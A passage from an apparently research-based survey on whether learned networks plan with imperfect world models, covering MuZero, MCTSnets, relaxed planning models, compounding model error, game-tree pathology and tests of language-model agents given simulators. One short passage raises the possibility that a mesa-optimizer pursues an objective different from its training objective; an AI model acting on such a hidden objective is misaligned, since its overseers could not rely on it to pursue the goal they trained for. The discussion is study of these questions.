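MuZero's model is good enough to plan with when the actions are close to those the agent would usually take, and the learned policy keeps the search near those actions. He et al. speculate that the model may help mainly by giving the network a richer way to represent values and policies, rather than by supporting planning. That seems too strong in general. Their planning tests removed the value network, which normally limits how far ahead the model has to predict, and the full agents played much better with search than without it throughout training. Their games are also much simpler than Go, where MuZero's search did as well as search with a perfect model.

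In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero on two board games and three Atari games, and added a decoder that turns its hidden states back into pictures. In the board games, the pictures grew blurry after many imagined moves but still broadly followed the real game. In the Atari games, they stayed close to the real game for about five steps, which is how far ahead the model predicted during training. Errors were generally larger in situations from early in training, which the final agent rarely meets.

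In Breakout, the decoder's images of the screen often left out the ball, yet the agent averaged about 359 points. The hidden state may still contain the ball's position in a form the decoder can't recover. Guei and colleagues conclude that planning can correct for errors in the model, though very large searches made play worse. They trained the decoder together with MuZero, which pushed the hidden states to resemble the screen, so an ordinary MuZero's hidden states may resemble it less.

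### The same search with a sham model

MuZero shows that search can work with a flawed model, but its success might come more from the extra computation than from what the model contains. *Learning to Search with MCTSnets* (Guez, Weber and colleagues, 2018) includes a control that separates these two effects.

MCTSnet is a network with the structure of a tree search, but trained components replace most of the hand-written rules. These components choose which imagined actions to follow, summarise each resulting board, pass information from later boards back to earlier ones and pick a move. The model it plans with is the true rules of Sokoban. MCTSnet was trained to imitate the moves of a much longer search. With 25 simulations per move, it solved 84% of levels.

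The control was the same architecture trained with a sham model in which every action leaves the board unchanged and earns no reward. This version had as many weights and could do as much computation, but its simulations contained no information about what pushing a box does. It solved fewer levels, so extra computation doesn't account for all of MCTSnet's success. The paper plots the gap as a curve but doesn't give a number for it.

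Throughout training, the sham version could learn to use its 25 simulations for something else, such as extra layers of processing. Replacing the model in an already trained MCTSnet would probably hurt performance more, because its other components would have learned to rely on real predictions.

A good model wasn't enough for good results either. An ordinary tree search with the same true rules and a learned value function solved only about 30% of levels with 25 simulations, and needed about 20 times as many simulations to match MCTSnet. Adding a learned policy to guide the search raised the 30% to about 65%. All three systems had a perfect model of the game, so the difference came from how they used it.

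### Simplifying on purpose

The flaws in MuZero's model are a by-product of training, but programmers sometimes deliberately give a planner an inaccurate model. Planners that describe actions by their preconditions and effects often use such a model to estimate how far a state is from the goal.

An action can make some facts true and others false. For example, driving a car from S to B makes it true that the car is at B and false that it is at S. In the **relaxed** version of a problem, the planner ignores every effect that makes a fact false, so the car ends up in both places.

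If the map also has a street from C back to S, and the driver has to visit both C and G, the shortest real trip is S-A-C-S-B-D-G, which takes six streets. In the relaxed version, five are enough, because the car still counts as being at S after it leaves and doesn't have to drive back. Facts only accumulate in a relaxed problem, so no action can undo what an earlier one achieved, which makes a plan much easier to find. Any real plan also works in the relaxed version, so the shortest relaxed plan is never longer than the shortest real one.

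The planner uses the relaxed distance only to choose which states to examine first, and still uses the true effects to work out where each action leads. A researcher who found just the relaxed model inside a network, in which a car can be in several places at once, might wrongly conclude that the network couldn't be planning.

In relaxed Sokoban, a pushed box counts as being on both its old square and its new one, and the new square still counts as free. A box that hasn't moved yet can still block another, but no push puts a box in another's way. A planner that relied only on this version would have trouble with levels where pushing one box blocks another. The Sokoban network also has trouble with these levels, but nobody has shown that it contains a relaxed model.

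People also seem to plan with simplified models. In *People Construct Simplified Mental Representations to Plan* (2022), Ho, Abel and colleagues asked participants to plan routes around obstacles in a maze, then asked how aware they had been of each obstacle. The answers fitted a theory in which people plan with a "construal", a simplified version of the maze that includes an obstacle only if including it improves the plan enough to justify the effort of keeping it in mind. The whole maze was visible, so on this theory people deliberately leave out details they could see.

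### Models that nobody trained to predict

A model can also arise without being trained to predict the future. *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (Freeman, Metz and Ha, 2019) begins with balancing a pole that is already nearly upright, a task for which almost any model is good enough.

A controller can balance a pole even with an inaccurate model. Suppose the pole's lean grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step unless corrected, but the factor in the controller's model is 1.5. At each step, the controller applies a correction of −1.5 times the lean, which would bring the pole upright in one step if the model were right. The new lean is actually 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3 times the old one, so a lean of 10 degrees becomes −3, then 0.9, then −0.27, and the pole settles. Any assumed factor between 0.2 and 2.2 would work, although a model with a factor of 1.5 overestimates an uncorrected lean about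 threefold after five steps.

For harder tasks, the researchers used a method they call observational dropout. At each step, the agent sees the real situation with a certain probability. Otherwise it sees the output of an internal network, which receives the previous observation and the agent's last action. Training rewards the agent only for doing the task, not for how well the internal network's output matches reality.

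Agents usually succeeded at swinging a hanging pole upright and balancing it when they saw only a tenth of the real observations, so the internal network must have supplied something useful the rest of the time. The researchers also trained new policies entirely inside some of these learned models. In one model, the pole came to rest at a tilt, which is physically wrong, but the policy trained there could still swing up a real pole and balance it briefly. Models learned this way produced better policies than models of the same size trained to predict the next observation, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers made the predictive model ten times wider.

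In another task, an agent moved around a grid to collect apples and avoid fires. One typical internal network learned to predict how the view shifts when the agent moves down or right, but not when it moves up or left. This partial transition model was good enough for the task.

These agents react to real or generated observations and don't compare plans while running, so they aren't examples of learned search. But they show that an agent trained on reward alone can learn how its environment changes and still have large gaps in that knowledge. If a network did learn to search through similar training, its model might well have gaps too.

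### Is "good enough" circular?

If a good-enough model just means one that the planner succeeded with, then the claim that successful planners have good-enough models is true by definition, and no planning success or failure could count against it.

Value equivalence avoids this by fixing the policies and value functions before the test. We can tell without watching the driver that the model with the jump to G will work for trips to G and fail for trips to D. A successful agent can also fail the test, as MuZero did when He and colleagues checked its model against its own policy.

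The harder problem is choosing which value functions the model must update correctly. Grimm and colleagues suggest two ways. The first uses the planning algorithm, which produces a particular series of value functions from a given starting point. Any model that gives the right updates for those functions, under all policies, will lead the algorithm to the same result as the true model. In general, working out that series requires the true model, but some problems have enough structure to limit which functions can appear. The second uses the agent's limits. If a driver can store only one value for each district of a city, two models with the same chances of moving between districts are equally good for her, however much they differ about individual streets.

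Both ways assume that the observer knows what the planner is trying to achieve. This is easy to know for MuZero, because its designers chose its reward. But a mesa-optimizer might have a different objective from the one it was trained on, so a world model that looks inadequate for the training objective could be good enough for the mesa-optimizer's own objective.

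## How far ahead a flawed model can look

A value-equivalent model only has to get each one-step update right, but a planner that looks far ahead uses its model many times in a row. Each predicted state becomes the input to the next prediction, so an early error can make every later prediction wrong.

Suppose each simulated step is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, and no later step corrects an earlier error. Then all k steps of a simulation are right with probability (1 − ε)^k.

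| Error per step | 10 steps all right | 50 steps all right | Steps until the chance drops below half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 69 |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 14 |

A planner that wants 50 steps to be right nine times out of ten needs an error rate of about 0.2% per step.

The formula is pessimistic in some ways. If a model puts the car on the wrong one of two parallel streets that end at the same square, its predicted position is right again once the car reaches the square. Many mistakes also don't change the ranking of plans. For a planner, the size of the error in a plan's score matters more.

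### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, bounds this distortion. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, prove a bound of this type. If the policy under evaluation is also the one that collected the model's training data, its real total reward falls short of the model's prediction by at most

2γr<sub>max</sub>ε / (1 − γ)².

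Here ε is the one-step error, the gap between the true and predicted probabilities of what happens next, averaged over the states the policy visits. The largest possible reward or penalty per step has size r<sub>max</sub>, and γ is the discount factor. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter. It is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

The effective horizon appears twice because looking further ahead gives the model more steps at which to make an error and leaves more future reward for each error to affect. The numerator has a single γ because an error about the next state affects rewards only from the next step onward. The 2 covers the worst case, in which the model predicts the best possible future when the worst would actually follow.

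With rewards between −1 and 1 and a one-step error of 1%, the bound is 1.8 for γ = 0.9, where the total discounted reward lies between −10 and 10. For γ = 0.99, the bound is 198 and the total lies between −100 and 100, so the bound rules out almost nothing. Real errors can be far smaller than the bound. They can also exceed it if the planner evaluates a policy unlike the one that collected the data, because that policy may visit states that are rare in the model's training data. Janner and colleagues add terms to the bound to account for this.

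Errors in the scores can lead the planner to choose a plan that is worse than the best one by at most twice the largest error. For example, if no score is off by more than 1 point, the best plan can look 1 point worse than it is and a rival 1 point better, so a rival the planner chooses is at most 2 points worse than the best plan.

### When a shorter view makes a better plan

Suppose a driver can earn 4 points by delivering a parcel one street away or 10 points by delivering one twenty streets away, but doesn't have time for both. Her map is wrong about 5% of streets, and a single wrong street ruins the delivery. The near parcel is worth 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 points on average, and the far one 0.95²⁰ × 10 = 3.6. If she trusts her map completely, she compares 4 with 10 and chooses the far one. If she looks only ten streets ahead, she delivers the near one and does slightly better on average. With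 an error rate of 1%, the far parcel is worth 8.2 points and the near one about 4, so by looking only ten streets ahead she loses more than half of what she could expect to earn.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, explain the effect as overfitting, in which a learner fits the accidents of its data. They let the planner use a lower discount factor than the task's own. When the planner's discount factor is zero, only immediate rewards count, so the same policy is best whatever the transitions are (unless there are ties). As the discount factor rises, more policies could be best under some transition function, until the set includes almost all of them. A planner with a long horizon is therefore choosing from a huge set of policies using a model built from limited data.

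They prove a bound on the planner's loss with two parts. One comes from looking less far ahead than the task requires, and is at most

(H<sub>task</sub> − H<sub>plan</sub>) × R<sub>max</sub>,

where the two H's are effective horizons and R<sub>max</sub> is the largest reward per step. The other comes from errors in the model. It grows with the planning horizon and shrinks as the data accumulate. The best horizon is usually somewhere in between, and more data make it longer.

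To test this, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds with 10 states and 2 actions. The tasks had an effective horizon of 100 steps, and the planner learned its model from 5 to 50 random walks of 10 steps each. The best planning discount rose with more data but averaged no more than about 0.65, which corresponds to looking about three steps ahead. These worlds are tiny, and their random transitions probably make distant planning less useful than it is on a street map.

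In another test, the planner had an accurate simulator of RockSample, a benchmark task, but could sample only a limited number of possible futures before each move. An intermediate search depth again worked best, and the best depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000. So even with a perfect model, the deepest search isn't always best if the planner can try only a small share of the possibilities.

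Planning over a short horizon also reduces reward, by an amount that depends on the task. *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* identifies features of the rewards and transitions that limit this loss when the model is accurate. On the five-street map, a driver at S who looks one street ahead and has no value estimates has no basis for choosing between A and B, even if her map is perfect.

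### Short simulations from real states

Janner and colleagues found a way to use a model over short distances in tasks that last 1,000 steps. A simulated sequence of steps is called a rollout. Instead of simulating a whole task from its beginning, their method picks states that the agent has really visited and simulates a few steps from each. It then trains the agent's policy on the results. (The policy picks actions without simulating anything, so this is not runtime search, but the simulations face the same depth limit as a planner's.)

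For rollouts of k steps, the part of the bound due to model error is 2r<sub>max</sub>kε/(1 − γ). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this part grows only linearly with k. With γ = 0.99, an error of 1% and ten steps, it is 20r<sub>max</sub> instead of 198r<sub>max</sub>. The bound's other terms arise because the rollouts start from states that an older policy reached, and these terms shrink as k increases.

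Under the first version of this bound, the best choice was k = 0, which means not using the model at all. That version assumed that the model quickly becomes unreliable as the policy changes. Janner and colleagues measured this effect and found that models trained on more data were more accurate under new policies. When they used an estimate from these measurements in the bound, some simulation became worthwhile, provided the model's error was low enough.

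In a simulated hopping task, rollouts that grew from 1 to 15 steps during training worked best. Keeping them at one step retained much of the benefit. The model was still fairly accurate over 200 steps, but rollouts of that length gave worse policies, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning. On a four-legged robot, the method needed 300,000 steps of real experience to perform as well as the same learning algorithm did without a model after 3 million.

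Rollouts can also be too short. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that in the extreme case, where training uses only the starting states, the resulting policy ignores the future.

### Search finds the flattering errors

So far, we have assumed that model errors affect plans by chance. Comparing many plans makes the problem worse, because the planner picks the plan with the highest score, and a plan can score high because of an error.

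Suppose a driver has one good route and 100 bad ones, and each bad route has a 1% chance of looking better than the good one. If she compares all the routes and takes the one that looks best, she has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of choosing a bad one. With 1,000 bad routes, she is almost certain to.

The same thing happens with smaller errors. If 100 plans are equally good and their scores contain independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score will be about 2.5 points too high on average. Looking further ahead also increases the number of candidate plans. With four choices at each step, there are 1,024 plans of five steps and more than a million plans of ten.

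Janner and colleagues reduced this problem by training several networks to predict the next state and choosing one at random for each simulated step. A policy that benefits from one network's mistake is unlikely to benefit from it at every step. In the hopping task, the rewards the model predicted for a trained policy closely matched the real ones. Across their tasks, the model tended to predict too little reward, whereas exploitation would make it predict too much. They attribute this to the short rollouts. The learned policy that guides MuZero's search also offers some protection, because it keeps the search near actions covered by the model's training data.

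### Deeper search, worse moves

Even a planner with perfect rules can do worse by looking further ahead if its scores for the positions it reaches are inaccurate. Programs for two-player games commonly use minimax search. The program looks a fixed number of moves ahead, an evaluator scores the positions there, and the program works back to the present, assuming each player will choose the move with the best score for them. Nau's *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* describes an infinite class of games in which searching deeper in this way leads to worse decisions, an effect called game-tree pathology.

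In a toy game, each position offers two moves. In a won position, exactly one move wins, and in a lost position neither does. An evaluator labels each position as won or lost, and each label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong.

In a lost position, both moves lead to positions that the opponent should win. If the evaluator is right about each position 90% of the time, it will be wrong about at least one of them, making the lost position look won, 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the time. A won position looks lost only 9% of the time, because the evaluator has to be wrong about the winning move and right about the other one. One move further back, the players' roles are switched, and the error rate is about 17% for both kinds of position. The error rate keeps growing with depth.

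| Moves searched | Chance of choosing the winning move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 83% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 7 | 64% |

These figures are for a program that picks at random when both moves look equally good. Picking at random every time would give 50%, so a seven-move search loses most of the evaluator's information.

Yet Zuckerman et al. note that in all popular games, including chess and checkers, programs that search deeper almost always play better. The toy game differs from chess in at least two ways. Its evaluator makes independent errors on neighbouring positions, whereas neighbouring positions in chess usually have a lot in common, and the evaluator is no more accurate near the end of the game than at the start. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) shows that the pathology disappears in a model with graded scores and a suitable description of the evaluator's errors. The effect also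 occurs without an opponent. *Thinking Too Much* investigates it in programs that find paths on maps from commercial computer games.

### Ways to see further

**Replanning** after each real move prevents errors from building up across a trip. A driver can plan six streets ahead, drive one, look at the street sign and plan again. Only the first turn of each plan has to be good, and the next plan starts from her true position. Replanning doesn't help if she can't undo a bad first turn, as when she trusts the false street A→G.

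She can also plan in **larger steps**. If each prediction has a 5% chance of being wrong, 25 predictions will all be correct 28% of the time, but five will all be correct 77% of the time. A model that predicts five streets at once can therefore predict much further ahead, as long as its five-street predictions are about as reliable as one-street predictions. People do something similar when they plan a trip as "motorway, ring road, side street".

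A planner can use a **value estimate at the frontier**, the last state it simulates, instead of simulating further. For example, a driver at S who looks one street ahead can use the values of A and B. The planner then needs an accurate model only up to the frontier, but it also needs accurate value estimates at the frontier.

Searching backward from the goal as well as forward from the start reduces the number of candidate paths, though it doesn't correct wrong streets in the model's map. With four choices at each step in both directions, a forward search over ten steps covers about a million paths, while two five-step searches that meet in the middle cover about 2,000. That leaves far fewer chances for an error to make a bad path look good. In tasks where small position errors add up, each half also accumulates error for only five steps before the planner checks whether the two ends meet.

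Some depth limits have nothing to do with the model's accuracy, such as the one that the tree-climbing transformer's number of layers imposes.

### Two planning experiments from 2026

*HaM-World* (2026) directly tests how far ahead a planner should look with a learned model. At each step, the planner, which controls simulated bodies, samples 128 sequences of actions and scores each by its predicted rewards plus a value estimate at the end. It repeats this six times, concentrating on the better sequences, then carries out one action and plans again. The researchers trained the model with a horizon of six steps, then changed the horizon without retraining.

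| Task | Reward at 6 steps | Best horizon tested | Reward at best horizon | Reward at 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 58.9 | 12 | 63.6 | 61.7 |
| Run | 184.4 | 14 | 196.2 | 168.1 |
| Spin an object with a finger | 254.0 | 6 | 254.0 | 36.0 |
| Reach a target with an arm | 150.6 | 6 | 150.6 | 126.0 |

The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps, and results on three of the four tasks were worse at 20 steps than at six. The model's prediction errors were 8 to 16 times as large after 20 steps as after three. The finger and arm tasks had the largest errors at 20 steps, and they were also the two tasks in which no horizon longer than six steps did better. This fits the idea that compounding errors hurt longer plans, but the planner's sampling may also have contributed. The planner tried the same number of sequences at a time at every horizon, so it covered longer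 plans more thinly, as in the RockSample test. The experiment covers only four tasks and one planner, with models trained for only 100,000 steps.

The same researchers also tested how well the planner ranks its options by giving it 64 action sequences in each of 600 situations and comparing its scores with the simulator's results. Its top-ranked sequence was the best one only 33% of the time. For a rival model, TD-MPC2, the figure was 15%, and its choices earned less reward on average (96.8 against 122.8). The better model was therefore useful even though it usually missed the best option.

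In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) reports an independent reproduction of LeWorldModel, a learned model that predicts compressed images. The task is to move a dot through two rooms joined by a door. The planner looks 25 video frames ahead in five large steps and scores each plan by how close its predicted end is to the goal. It carries out the whole chosen plan before making another.

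Singh compared three trained models. One-step error is each model's error divided by the error from guessing that nothing moves, so a value of 1 is no better than that guess. The other columns show the percentage of goals reached at two goal distances and two move limits.

| Model | One-step error | Goal 25 frames away, 50 moves | Goal 100 frames away, 50 moves | Goal 100 frames away, 150 moves |
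|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's earlier version | 0.829 | 78 | 54 | 80 |
| Original authors' version | 0.410 | 84 | 12 | 14 |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.116 | 94 | 20 | 26 |
| Random moves | – | 18 | 0 | 2 |

Models that predicted better also planned better when the goal was near, but the worst predictor was by far the best planner when the goal was distant. With 50 moves, the two better predictors ended up further from distant goals, on average, than if they had moved at random, usually because they overshot.

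Singh suggests that an accurate model may lead the planner to commit to extreme moves, but he hasn't tested this. The two better predictors also used three frames of history while the worst used one, so history length might explain the result. The planner predicts only 25 frames ahead, so it scores progress toward a goal 100 frames away by distance alone. The failures may therefore come from a misleading score at the end of those 25 frames rather than from the predictions. The comparison covers three models, each trained once, with 50 trials per figure. This is enough to show that one-step accuracy doesn't reliably predict long-range planning performance, but not to explain why.

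### Where the errors lie

An average error rate leaves out the location of the errors, which can matter more than their number. A map with ten wrong streets out of 1,000 has an error rate of 1%, wherever those streets are. If they are scattered at random, a route of 50 streets has about a 60% chance of avoiding them all. If they are all in one district, a route that stays out of that district avoids them however long it is. If one of them is the only bridge over a river, every route across the river fails, even one of two streets.

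A planner can take advantage of this if it can estimate where its model is weak. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) modifies Janner and colleagues' method to adapt the rollouts to an estimate of where the model is reliable. Without such an estimate, a planner may fail like Lu and colleagues' maze agent, which got stuck in loops where its map was poor.

A patchy model limits how far ahead a search can usefully look, and the limit depends on the starting point. Finding that a network's model is patchy doesn't show whether the network searches. A driver whose map is reliable for only three streets in any direction can still compare every three-street route, and will choose well whenever looking three streets ahead is enough.

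## Whether a good world model is enough to produce search

A network can search with an incomplete world model, and it may never search even if its model is perfect. Arguably, though, few trained networks would have such a good model and not use it to search. A network that can predict where each action leads only has to try a few actions in its model and keep the best, and training should find such a useful addition.

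The main arguments for this come from Hubinger and colleagues. They claim only that some tasks make training favour search, not that a world model is enough, but their reasons apply most strongly to a network that already has a world model.

One reason is that search adapts to new situations, because it works out an answer for the case at hand. Suppose training can apply P bits of optimization across N tasks, each of which needs a completely different policy. Building a search that contributes x bits to every task uses up f(x) of the P bits, and the rest goes into stored responses, divided among the tasks. Each task then receives

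(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P is 1,000 and each bit of search uses 50 of it. With 10 tasks, using all of P for stored responses gives each task 100 bits, while using all of it for search gives each task 20. With 100 tasks, stored responses give each task only 10 bits, while search still gives 20.

Search can also be a compact way to store a complicated policy. A list of every turn through a long maze takes more space than a general procedure for solving mazes. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that if training favours short programs, it might produce a network that solves all mazes after training on only one.

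Their remaining argument concerns worlds with people in them. People plan, so a network that predicts them may need some machinery for planning, which it could reuse to choose its own actions. This comes closest to saying that a good world model produces search. To predict a taxi driver's next turn, for example, a network might work out the driver's best route. (It might also have learned where drivers usually turn.)

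Hubinger and colleagues call their formula a toy model. It assumes that tasks have nothing in common, which is unrealistic for driving or chess, where one rule helps in many situations. Search also adapts to a new situation only if the world model and the evaluator still work there. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, but a search may not help until most of its parts are in place. The Sokoban network shows that training can overcome this obstacle, though it rarely did so for the small transformers trained on larger graphs.

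### What a map leaves out

Suppose an assistant has a perfect copy of the five-street map but only answers "Which turns are legal here?" It answers "A or B" at S, "C" at A, "D" at B and "G" at D, and reports no legal turns at C or G. Every answer is right, but none gives a route to G. A driver who starts at S and picks randomly among the legal turns will get stuck at C half the time.

To search, the assistant would also need:

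- **a source of candidates**, which strings the answers together into S-A-C and S-B-D-G;
- **an evaluator with an objective**, which prefers the route that ends at G;
- **enough serial computation** to look up S, then B, then D, since a single look-up at S gives no reason to prefer B to A;
- **a link from the result to the action**, so that the better route decides which way the car turns;
- **a training signal that rewards the cost**, because if every training trip runs from S to G, memorising three turns earns just as much.

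The Othello network trained on random legal games is a real system much like the assistant. It passed the tests of coherence almost perfectly, but nothing in its training rewarded winning. Leela comes closer to having everything search needs, since its policy head can propose moves and its value head can evaluate positions. But it can still fail to act on a winning move it has found, as in the puzzles of Sandmann and colleagues, where its later layers override the move.

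### Agents that received a model

Researchers have tested what a network needs besides a model by supplying the model themselves. In *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Weber, Racanière and colleagues first trained a network to predict the next Sokoban screen and reward from the current screen and an action, then built an agent around that network.

Before each move, the agent simulates one possible future for every available action. A small network that imitates the agent's policy chooses every action after the first. An encoder summarizes each simulated future as a whole and learns which parts are useful. The agent's final layers combine these summaries with the output of an ordinary network that takes only the real screen as input.

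The agent solved 85% of levels with five-step simulations and over 90% with 15-step simulations. A standard network without a model solved under 60%, and a larger one solved 70%. Replacing the agent's model with one that just returns the current screen made performance far worse, so the predictions mattered as well as the extra computation.

The most informative comparison for the sufficiency claim is with an agent that kept the accurate model but had no encoder. This agent simulated each action, added up the predicted rewards and a learned value for the last state, and favoured the action with the highest total. It did only about as well as the standard network with no model, so an accurate model and a simple way of comparing actions brought little or no benefit here. With a less accurate model, it failed badly, while the full agent still did well. The encoder may not account for the whole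 difference between the two agents, because the simplified agent also lacked the ordinary network's output and its curves come from single training runs.

*Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) leaves more of the planning to the agent. It divides planning into four skills: searching for new plans, evaluating them, summarising the comparison and carrying out the best one. Learning all four at once is hard, especially with a model that makes mistakes, so the design makes each skill easier.

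The agent usually takes 19 imaginary steps in a learned model before each real one. At every imaginary step, it chooses an action to try and whether to return to the real state and start another plan. It also receives a summary, usually fewer than 100 numbers, of the model's predicted rewards and values, the average and best results so far for each action, and how often it has tried each one. Chung and colleagues provide this summary because it would be difficult for a network to learn from 19 complete predicted states. The agent receives no reward for imaginary steps, so it learns to plan only because planning improves its real moves.

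After 50 million frames, this agent solved 94.5% of Sokoban levels, while the same learning algorithm without the added structure solved 56.7%. The two differ in several ways, including the model, the summaries and the amount of computation before each move, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. The agent learned how to use the model, but its designers supplied a place to try actions, a way to start again and a running score. Guez and colleagues' Sokoban network learned to plan without being given any of these.

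### Is anyone searching the maze?

Mazes clearly show the difference between having a map and searching it. In one kind of experiment, researchers train a small transformer on text that lists which squares connect, followed by a start, a target and the correct path. The network can output a step through a wall, so it has to learn from examples that paths follow the connections.

If a probe can read every connection in the maze from the network's activations, the network represents the map. But it might use the map only to avoid walls, without searching for a route. The tree-climbing transformer in effect solves mazes without loops. Probes showed only that it collects the connections, and causal scrubbing was needed to show that it follows them.

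A maze without loops is a weak test of search because a program can solve it by removing dead ends. On the street map, the program would remove C, then A, which has no way out once C is gone, leaving S-B-D-G. This method uses the map at run time and responds to a new goal, but it never proposes a route and scores it.

A better test uses a maze with two routes to the target. Researchers could alter the network's activations to remove a distant connection on its preferred route, then check its next step. A network that uses the map only to avoid walls would keep going until it reached the gap, while one that plans should change course immediately. Changing course still wouldn't show that the network compares routes, since a trained rule could turn the whole map directly into a next step. Stronger evidence would be finding both routes in the activations at once, with competition between them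 deciding the move, as in the Sokoban network.

### When recall is better

Search takes computation every time it runs. If finding a route takes 1,000 look-ups on a map, a driver who makes the same trip 100 times needs 100,000 look-ups to search each time, but only about 1,100 to search once and remember the route. If all 100 trips are different, remembering routes doesn't reduce the number of look-ups.

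A table can store the next turn for every trip in a city without using much memory. The Manhattan map in the taxi experiment has almost 21 million pairs of location and destination, so at one byte per turn the table would take about 21 megabytes. A program could use a perfect map to fill the table in advance, then drive without the map. This would not work for Sokoban, which has far too many situations to list.

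Limits on running time also favour recall over search. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to push work into training, and a penalty on program length to favour search. A network that can save intermediate results between steps has more time to search than one that must answer in a single pass. Adding a hand-written search program discourages learned search, because the network has less to gain from learning its own.

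Chess offers a test of how far recall can go, and of Hubinger and colleagues' suggestion that strong play would require something like an internal tree search. In 2024, a DeepMind transformer with 270 million weights reached a rating of 2895 in fast games on Lichess without a conventional search program. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, point out that the same system rated only 2299 in a tournament against other programs. It also did some comparison, since it chose each move by scoring the position after every legal one.

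Some researchers regard Leela's newest released network as the strongest chess player that chooses each move in one pass. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that it beat a human player rated above 2100 in all five games. Miłosz and colleagues prefer to call such networks master-level, because nobody has tested them in games with long thinking times. Programs with explicit search remain much stronger. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for the search program Stockfish and 3444 for Leela with search, though these aren't comparable with Lichess ratings.

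Leela's network learned from games played with search, and it was trained to predict how often the search had tried each move. Much of the comparison between moves was therefore done before the network played on its own. The network may still do more than recall, since Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead in a network of the same family. Running a network without the search program therefore doesn't rule out search inside the network.

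Tactical skill is not a reliable measure of playing strength either. Miłosz and colleagues trained the Leela network further by having it play against itself without search. Its accuracy on mate-in-four puzzles rose from 77% to 81%, while its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. A version trained only on puzzles made the study's largest tactical gains, which may reflect better look-ahead, but lost about 260 rating points.

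### Agents with a simulator on offer

Language-model agents allow a more direct test, because researchers can give them a working world model and see whether they use it. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested nine vision-language models on four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake, navigating rooms, controlling a robot arm and playing Sokoban. At each step, an agent could either act in the environment or try an action in an exact copy of it. The copy made no errors, so inaccurate predictions could not explain any failure to benefit from it.

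| Model | Success without simulator | Success with simulator | Tasks in which it used the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | Over 99% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |

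Six of the nine models did worse on average when they had the simulator, and only the two GPT-5 models did better. Requiring agents to simulate before acting lowered average results on every kind of task. Qian and colleagues found that agents often got stuck in loops, planned repeatedly without making progress, or misread the simulated result. Agents also tended to use the simulator to confirm a single guess instead of comparing several.

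Part of the loss may come from the experiment's rules. In the published procedure, simulated and real actions count toward the same step limit, so an agent that simulates has fewer steps left to finish the task. Agents that simulated more also failed more, but difficult tasks could have caused both. None of the tested agent models is current, and the study included no Claude or Gemini models, so newer agents may do better. Still, access to a perfect world model wasn't enough for the agents in this study.

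Training can change how agents use a simulator. In *WM-R1*, Han and Qian (2026) worked with phone-operating agents whose simulator takes a screenshot and a proposed action and generates the screen expected to follow. In one example, the agent simulates a tap that misses the search bar. It then simulates a tap further to the left, sees the bar become active, and only then taps for real. This is a small runtime search, because the agent evaluates two candidate taps and chooses between them.

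On a set of Android tasks, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded 22.4% of the time alone. A fixed program that proposed actions, simulated them and selected one raised this to 28.7%. After training with the simulator, the agent reached 39.8%. Its simulator calls also fell from about 4.2 per task to 1.8. Han and Qian interpret this as the agent learning when simulation is worthwhile, but their reward favoured successful attempts with fewer calls, so some decline was to be expected.

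Better planning may not explain most of the improvement either, because the simulator also served as the training environment. A version that acted without written reasoning, and therefore without the simulator calls inside it, still reached 34.6%, keeping about 12 of the 17 points gained. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the more general possibility that learning to predict the world can improve a policy that never consults a world model when it runs. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) takes this approach, training a single model to predict and then act instead of building a separate model for tree search.

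### Easy to add, or already there?

Someone who thinks a good world model is enough can reply that the missing parts would take only a few lines of code. The code could query the map assistant for legal turns, keep a list of routes and stop at G. The combined system would then find S-B-D-G without any change to the assistant's knowledge.

Researchers build similar systems from language models. In *TESS* (2026), a language model writes a simulator once, as code that gives each action's preconditions and effects, and a separate search procedure uses it. The agent in *MCP-Cosmos* (2026) tries out software tools in a world model, and then a language model or a tree search picks the plan. *ParallelWorld* (2026) divides the work among a planner that proposes actions, a simulator that predicts their results and a verifier that evaluates them.

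Results from the small Qwen model suggest why a program can help a model benefit from a simulator when simply offering it one does not. In Qian and colleagues' tasks, the model rarely used a perfect simulator and gained nothing on average. On Han and Qian's phone tasks, an imperfect simulator helped the same model once a program made it propose actions and select among them. The tasks differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the program supplied the steps that agents in Qian and colleagues' study tended to leave out.

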